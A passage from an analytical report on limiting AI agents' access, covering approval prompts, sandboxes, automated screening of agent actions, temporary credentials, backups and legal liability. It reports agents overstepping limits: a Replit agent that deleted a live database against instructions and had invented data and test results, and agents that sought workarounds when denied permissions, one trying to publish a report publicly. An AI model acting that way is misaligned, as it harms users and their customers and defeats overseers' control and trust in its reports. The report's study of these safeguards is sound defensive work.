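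The third group could have answered "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport, and Yan added extra people to this group later instead of assigning everyone at random. Still, an "ask" rule postpones the decision until a time when the person may be busy. For anything in the last box of the rating table, "never" is safer unless the manager is sure someone will read the request.

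#### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can work freely because its tools can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a sandbox reduced Claude Code's requests for approval by 84 percent. The protection a sandbox provides doesn't depend on a person staying alert or guessing what the agent meant to do.

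A sandbox has to be set up correctly. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone must configure each new tool, and a job that needs the internet breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't protect the data the shop puts inside it. If the engineers made their test records by copying real customers' records, the agent could still read those customers' addresses.

#### Automated screening

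Claude Code's auto mode is a compromise between asking the user to approve every action and never asking. Some actions, such as reading files or editing the project's own code, go ahead without a check. For the rest, a separate AI model decides whether to approve the action based on the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

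The check has two stages. The first is quick and blocks anything doubtful, and the second examines more carefully whatever the first blocked. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have stopped 8.5 percent, and the two together stopped 0.4 percent. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decisions back to a person.

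Auto mode blocked 89.0 percent of the clearly dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. It caught 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it had allowed. Adding a tired reviewer to auto mode would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent.

Auto mode did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. It missed 17 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic gives "clean up old branches" as an example of a request too vague to authorise deleting shared copies of code.

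The results look much worse in Yang and colleagues' study, where Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. The difference makes sense because the paid testers saw obviously dangerous commands, while many of the actions in Yang and colleagues' study were ordinary deletions that happened to hit someone else's files. Screening is good at catching commands that nobody should run, but it can't identify particular records as a colleague's unless someone has supplied that information.

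| Method | What still got through in tests | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves each step | 86% of clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic), 40% of overreach (Yan) | Constant interruptions and fading attention |
| A sandbox | No comparable figure, but mistakes inside it remain possible | Setting up each new tool |
| Automated screening | 11% of clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic), 54–93% of out-of-scope actions after vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | Some safe actions blocked |

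Anthropic sells auto mode and ran most of these tests, so it had a reason to want a good result. It made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but it still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

For the test-record job, the shop could use a sandbox, leave screening on and ask a person just one question. Before deleting anything, the agent would show the manager how many records it had selected and a random sample of 20. If 10 percent of the selected records were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them 88 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were wrong, the chance would fall to 18 percent, so the shop still needs a backup.

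### Testing recovery

A backup counts as a way to undo a mistake only after somebody has successfully restored it. The shop can test this by copying last night's backup into an empty database, timing the copy and checking that the orders add up. If the shop makes its backup at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the live database at 5 p.m., the shop still loses 15 hours of orders, or 600 orders at 40 an hour. The manager should account for that loss when rating the deletion.

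Someone should also use the agent's credential to try to delete the backup. If that works, a single mistake could destroy both the records and their backup.

### The same job with two kinds of access

Suppose the test database holds 12,000 fake customers, and 3,000 of them are old enough to delete. The live database holds 200,000 real customers, and 140,000 of them joined before 2026.

In the first set-up, the agent uses an administrator's standing access. One password opens both databases and the backups, and it never expires.

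In the second case, the agent gets a credential that works only on the test database and expires after an hour. The database software stops it after 3,100 deletions, which leaves a little room for a miscount. The backup is in a separate account that the agent can't reach, and the machine holds no other passwords.

| Mistake | Lost with the administrator's access | Lost with the temporary credential |
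| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent opens the live database and deletes every customer from before 2026 | 140,000 real customers' records | Nothing, because the credential doesn't work there |
| It reverses the date and deletes the new test records | 9,000 test records that engineers still need | At most 3,100 test records, until staff restore them |
| It deletes the backups to free some space | Every backup the password opens | Nothing |
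| A planted instruction misleads it a month later | Anything the password opens | Nothing, because the credential has expired |

The agent is equally likely to make mistakes in both columns. A better cap would check how many records each command would delete before running it, and reject one that would delete 9,000. The reversed date would then cause no loss unless the agent deleted the records in smaller batches.

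With the second set-up, the agent could still delete 3,000 of the wrong test records without reaching the cap. Engineers would lose whatever they had added since the last backup, but customers would lose nothing.

The first set-up is tempting to keep because it will seem fine on most nights. If the agent opened the wrong database once in every 500 runs, and the shop ran the job nightly, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year would be about 52 percent (1 − 0.998³⁶⁵).

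### Taking access back early

The shop should remove the agent's access when the job ends and check that the old credential no longer works. Sometimes it should remove access sooner. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had already invented data and test results, which might have been reason enough to stop it.

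That case comes from Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, which models when to withdraw an agent's authority. Its central idea is that errors cluster. An agent that misreads a file may act on the misreading and then misunderstand the result. Yan, Roze and colleagues borrow a formula first developed for other events that come in bursts, in which each incident temporarily raises the expected rate of further incidents.

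With invented numbers, suppose an agent normally causes 0.1 incidents an hour. Each incident adds 0.4 to that rate, and the addition halves every 30 minutes. At *t* minutes after a single incident, the rate is

0.1 + 0.4 × (1/2)^(*t*/30).

Suppose a supervisor costs $60 an hour and prevents every incident, and an incident costs the shop $200. Supervision is worth paying for while the incident rate is above 60/200, or 0.3 an hour. Just after an incident the rate is 0.5, so a person should take over. The rate falls to 0.3 after 30 minutes, and the agent can work alone again.

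If each incident also costs customers $200, the total cost is $400 and the threshold drops to 0.15, so the supervisor should stay for 90 minutes. A shop that ignores its customers' losses would end supervision an hour too early.

The full model also includes a penalty for each handover and lets the supervisor choose how carefully to check. In simulations, its policy did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. The evidence from real agents is more limited. Knowing about earlier errors improved predictions in two collections of agent records, but one test covered only 52 incidents, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The errors could also cluster partly because difficult jobs produce many of them, whether or not one causes the next.

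A rule like this also depends on a warning, and a very fast deletion may happen without one. Yan, Roze and colleagues themselves treat permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence.

### When limits are too tight

One objection is that this caution wastes the agent's value. Companies use agents because they work quickly without much help, and a manager who has to prepare a credential for every job may decide it would be easier to do the work by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". That is a reasonable default for a power station, but it would rule out a lot of useful work at an online shop with good backups.

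Interruptions do seem to reduce output. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25 percent more code changes than others, although keener programmers may be more likely to switch it on. But narrow limits need not cause frequent interruptions. Yang and colleagues' extra sentence tightened the limits and also reduced the share of legitimate actions that the checkers blocked, from between 10 and 42 percent to 2 or 3 percent. The agent with the temporary credential also needs less supervision than the one with the administrator's password, because it can do little damage.

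The cost of setting limits still matters, and it can expose moral hazard. Suppose the temporary credential takes 20 minutes and costs $20 to prepare. It prevents a 1 in 500 chance of a deletion that would cost the shop $8,000 and its customers $32,000. A shop that counts only its own losses expects to save $16, so it would skip the work, even though the expected saving is $80 when customers' losses are included. If the shop can reuse the set-up every night, its own expected savings exceed the $20 cost by the second night.

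People usually work around limits that are too tight. Some give agents their personal and work logins, which NIST, the US standards agency, says has become common. Others give blanket approval. By June 2026, 5 percent of people using Claude Code from the command line had set it to run any shell command without asking, and another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

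People may have used these workarounds because the prompts annoyed them, not because the limits were too narrow. In a pre-screening of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. When the software offered permissions with a clear boundary, such as one folder, people granted them 3.5 times as often as under the ordinary design. The study is too small to settle the matter, but it suggests that limited permissions should be as quick to grant as blanket approval.

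Refusing an agent a permission can also lead it to try something worse. Agents often look for another route when they lack a permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website, and auto mode blocked it. When an agent keeps hitting the same limit, someone should find out what it needs and either grant only that or end the job.

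The shop can check for these signs each month by counting shared logins, blanket rules and refused requests that someone later approved. It can also mix a harmless but obviously wrong request in with the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the reviewer approves it, the shop should send that reviewer fewer requests.

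## Making the operator bear the cost of failure

An operator that sets its own agent's limits also decides how much to spend on safety. The shop would skip $20 of work on a temporary credential because customers would bear most of the loss from a deletion. It would do the work if it had to pay a small part of their loss. With a 1 in 500 chance of a deletion, the work is worthwhile once the shop stands to lose more than $10,000. It already stands to lose $8,000, so it would need to bear only a little over $2,000 of the customers' $32,000 loss.

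The same thing happens in the earlier model, where a failure costs the operator $1 million and outsiders another $1 million. Suppose that after each failure the operator must also pay a charge to the people harmed.

| Charge per failure | Access the operator picks | Chance of failure | Operator's expected gain | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 500 | 6.67 | 4.4% | 67 | 44 |
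| 1,000 | 5 | 2.5% | 50 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 25 | 38 |

The best charge equals the outsiders' loss. Nobody will know that loss exactly, but charging half or three times that amount is still far better than charging nothing.

There is evidence that charges like this change behaviour. The Israeli drivers in Weisburd's study had fewer accidents when an accident cost them more. There seems to be no comparable study of companies that run AI agents.

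### A manager who answers for the agent

A company can start by naming a manager for each agent who answers for what it does. This would help with the dormant agents that Arrakis found, which kept their access because nobody owned them.

The EU's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models has a more elaborate version. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these companies must say who owns each risk, who oversees it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the risk is under control. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An online shop can do without four roles, but its named manager needs the authority to refuse access and the time to read the logs.

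A company can abuse this arrangement by naming the junior clerk who confirms the agent's requests. The clerk then takes the blame for a failure, while the sales manager who demanded a clean customer list by Monday has no reason to behave differently next time. The company should name someone who could have refused the agent access.

The opposite problem arises when a manager would lose their job over a failure but gets no credit for the agent's work, because their safest choice is then to grant the agent no access at all. It is fairer to review the manager's access decisions every few months, even if nothing has gone wrong, and to count what the agent achieved as well.

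### Charging the team that granted access

The team that wants an agent often doesn't pay for its failures. If the sales team's agent deletes customer records, engineers restore the backup out of their own budget. In the model, if other teams absorbed half of the operator's loss of 1,000, the sales team would choose 20 points of access and the chance of failure would be 40 percent. That would hurt the company as well as its customers, so even a selfish company should charge the cost of a failure to the team that granted the access.

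But a selfish company would charge the team only for the company's own 1,000. It has no financial reason to charge the team for the customers' 1,000 unless somebody can make the company pay it.

Charges also apply only to failures that people discover. If they discover half, a charge of 1,000 costs the operator an average of 500 per failure, so the operator grants 6.67 points of access instead of 5. Doubling the charge to 2,000 brings access back to 5. The right charge is the outsiders' loss divided by the chance of discovery. If people discovered only one failure in ten, the charge would have to be 10,000, which many firms couldn't pay.

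A charge for failures can also make them less likely to be discovered, because it gives people a reason not to look. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and hide what they learn about a failure in case it proves negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance.

Charging teams less for failures they report than for hidden ones the company discovers can encourage reporting. Suppose a team pays 1,000 for a failure it reports, and has a 50 percent chance of getting away with one it hides. Reporting is cheaper on average if the charge for a discovered failure is more than 2,000. At 2,500, for example, hiding a failure costs 1,250 on average. The company should also keep the agent's logs where the team can't delete them.

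### Dividing losses with the supplier

An agent's supplier could share the losses, but standard contracts leave most of them with the operator. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's business terms, which cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under a cap like this, if the shop paid $200 a month, it could recover at most $2,400 of a $40,000 loss, or 6 percent. Other model makers offer similar terms, although the big suppliers protect business customers against intellectual property claims.

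Suppliers have a reasonable argument for some limit on their liability. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a supplier can't anticipate how customers will use its agents. But customers may be unable to spot or fix a defect in an agent.

A supplier that reimbursed the operator for every loss would also recreate the moral hazard. If the law made the operator pay outsiders 1,000 and the supplier then refunded it, the operator would go back to granting 10 points of access.

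It makes more sense to divide losses by who could have prevented them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that an agent's provider should answer for the agent acting outside its authorised scope or using a cancelled permission. The operator could then pay for damage the agent does with access it was meant to have. For example, the supplier would pay if its software kept using a credential the shop had cancelled, while the shop would pay if it had handed over the administrator's password for a small job. Vague instructions such as "clean up old records" will still cause arguments, which are easier to settle if the shop has written down exactly what the agent may change.

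A contract between a business and its vendor does not stop an injured customer from suing. A law firm quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) warns that such agreements "do not bind consumers or regulators".

### What customers can claim in court

Gabison and Xian examine how US law might treat harm done through an AI agent, starting from the rules for people who delegate work to other people. The examples below apply their analysis to the shop.

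| Type of claim | What the customer would have to show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligent selection | The operator chose the agent carelessly | The shop never checked whether the agent was suitable for live data |
| Negligent supervision | The operator failed to monitor or control it with reasonable care | Nobody watched an overnight run on the live database |
| Vicarious liability | The agent did wrong while carrying out its assigned work | The agent deleted the wrong records during the merge |
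| Product liability, usually against the supplier | A defect in the agent caused the harm | The agent's software ignored a limit it was supposed to enforce |

Vicarious liability would give the operator the strongest reason to take care, because the operator could be made to pay even if it had chosen and supervised the agent well. But that rule developed for employees, and courts may not extend it to software. Courts also decide case by case whether software counts as a product or a service. A product claim usually brings strict liability, under which the defendant pays even if it took reasonable care.

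The amount of supervision that counts as reasonable depends on the job. In Gabison and Xian's example, an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. If a system is too opaque to establish what went wrong, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy writes that jurors may also treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as a sign of poor safeguards, and advises companies to document their controls. The shop's record of what it allowed the agent to do, and why, could therefore become its main defence.

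Courts and legislators have been reluctant to let companies blame their AI, as Air Canada found. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from blaming an AI system they built, changed or used, PYMNTS reports. But a customer still needs grounds for a claim.

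Two other US cases could matter to operators. A court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of recruitment software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, people could sue a supplier directly as well as the company using its tool. In March 2026 another court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into people's Amazon accounts, which the customers had agreed to but Amazon hadn't. The case is on appeal, and until it ends operators shouldn't assume that a user's permission is enough to enter another company's system.

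Some harm may have no legal remedy. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

Congress is considering bills to close this gap by making developers liable. One would apply if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and a draft of another would apply even if they had taken reasonable care. In the model, if the developer paid the outsiders' 1,000, the operator would still grant 10 points of access, unless the developer charged more for broad access or refused to allow it. Some senators also want users of advanced models to be liable, according to Law360's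 *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, which would directly affect the operator's decision.

### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law. It treats software as a product, and a company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must compensate people if a defect injures them, harms them psychologically or destroys their non-professional data, even without proof of fault. The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape that duty to the victim.

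The directive doesn't cover people who only lose money. In October, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who gave their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses themselves.

The new rules would therefore do little for the shop's customers. A late refund is a loss of money, and the shop isn't a manufacturer if it only uses a supplier's agent on its own records. It would become one if it sold a shopping assistant under its own name. The rules wouldn't help the car-rental firms in the PocketOS case either, because their bookings were business data. Giving an agent too much access may not count as a defect in the agent, so the operator's most important decision stays under each country's ordinary negligence law.

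The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it back, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Act's rules for high-risk systems won't apply before December 2027.

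### Insurance with a deductible

Insurance makes outsiders more likely to be paid, but it can also undo the effect of liability. Suppose the law makes the operator pay outsiders the full 1,000, and the operator can insure against that liability. A fair premium just covers the insurer's expected payments.

| Cover for the outsiders' 1,000 | Access the operator picks | Fair premium | Operator's expected gain |
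| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Full, at a fixed premium | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Everything above a 500 deductible | 6.67 | 22 | 44 |
| Full, at a premium that rises with access | 5 | 25 | 50 |

An operator with full cover at a fixed premium has no reason to care about outsiders' losses once it has paid, so it grants 10 points. The insurer expects this and charges 100, which wipes out the operator's gain. A deductible of 500 prevents much of the damage, and outsiders still receive full compensation.

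Deductibles matter more here than in many other kinds of insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that moral hazard is usually worse when a policy covers harm to other people. Someone insured against their own injuries still wants to avoid them, but the shop's manager feels none of the customers' inconvenience.

The table's last row is the best arrangement, because the operator is fully covered and still grants only 5 points. But it requires the insurer to know how much access the agent has. CSIS reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed mostly on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and inconsistently enforced. An AI insurer could do better by asking for a list of each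 agent's permissions and checking it against the live system. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly warns that insurance risks moral hazard unless liability depends partly on verifying an agent's constraints.

### Cover that may already have gone

Many operators may have less insurance than they think. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies used to cover losses involving AI because nothing in the policies excluded them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions of the exclusion. In July the office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

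More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April, according to press reports that CSIS cites. Insurers that file may not use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Insurers particularly fear that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of losses at different companies at once. A deductible doesn't solve that problem, because it makes each customer more careful but doesn't make their losses less correlated.

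An operator that knows it has no cover has a good reason to limit its agent, but one that wrongly believes it has cover may behave as recklessly as an insured operator. Its customers may then find that nobody can compensate them. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, says this kind of ignorance is common.

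The shop should check its policies for exclusions before each renewal. It should also check how its cyber policy defines "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover an agent's actions. A general liability policy may not cover deleted order histories in any case, since insurers have spent years removing digital losses from those policies.

These gaps make it harder to deal with firms too small to pay for the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, but if nobody would sell cover to small firms, requiring it would in effect ban them from using agents. Specialist insurers do offer AI cover, with limits of up to $25 million or $50 million per company. A government could start by requiring insurance for the riskiest uses, where a firm that can't find cover probably shouldn't go ahead.

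### When strict liability deters useful work

*The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that an operator with full liability will keep tight control of its agent and limit what the agent can achieve. Some of this restriction is desirable, since full liability in the model halved access but raised total value from 0 to 50.

The objection is stronger when other people share the benefits. Suppose the agent costs 60 to set up, and under strict liability the operator expects to gain only 50 before that cost, so it abandons the project. That is the right decision if nobody else benefits. But if the agent would also give customers faster service worth 30 to them, which the operator couldn't charge for, the project would have been worth 20 overall.

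A negligence rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose courts consider 5 points of access reasonable and make the operator compensate outsiders only if it grants more. The operator grants 5, leaves outsiders with an expected loss of 25 and expects to gain 75 before set-up costs. It would go ahead even if customers got no benefit, although the project would then lose 10 overall. Hawthorne raises this concern in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asking whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't remove the risk to others.

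Strict liability therefore suits agents that mostly benefit the operator, such as one that cuts the shop's own costs. Negligence is easier to defend when the public gets much of the benefit, but then the public also bears the losses from accidents that careful operators still have.

### When a duty works better than payment afterwards

The alternative is to require precautions before an agent starts work. US regulators did this when they made brokers check orders before the orders reached the exchange.

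A duty like this works even if nobody would have traced the failure or the operator couldn't have paid for it. In the model, a charge of 1,000 would barely affect an operator with almost no assets, while a firm limit of 5 points gives the best result for that operator. Duties also make more sense when each victim loses too little to sue, or when money can't repair the harm, as when an agent sends a customer's medical details to strangers.

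Whoever sets a duty has to know the right limit, which is its weakness. If a new agent failed half as often, an operator that paid for all the losses would raise access from 5 to 10, but a rule that still capped access at 5 would hold total value at 75 instead of 100. Duties therefore suit precautions that nearly every operator should take, such as tested backups, credentials that expire and a cap on irreversible actions. For choices that depend on the job, it is better to make operators pay for losses afterwards.

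The duty should fall on whoever grants the access, because they can still prevent the failure. That person or company isn't always the operator. Railway could have made its narrow tokens the easiest to create, which would have protected every customer at once and probably cost less than having each customer discover the danger. Gabison and Xian describe a similar principle from law and economics, which assigns liability to whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply.

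A company that has met its duties shouldn't escape payment altogether, or it will have no reason to fix a danger that the rules missed. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the operator deposits a bond before the agent starts and forfeits money from it after verified harm. The operator can lose no more than the bond if the agent stays within its authorised limits, but faces unlimited liability if the agent exceeds them.

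The bond partly solves the problem of firms that can't pay, because the money is set aside in advance. But the design is mathematical, and nobody seems to have tried it with real operators. It also depends on setting both the limits and the bond correctly. In the model, an operator with a bond of 500 would still grant 6.67 points of access unless the authorised limits capped it at 5.
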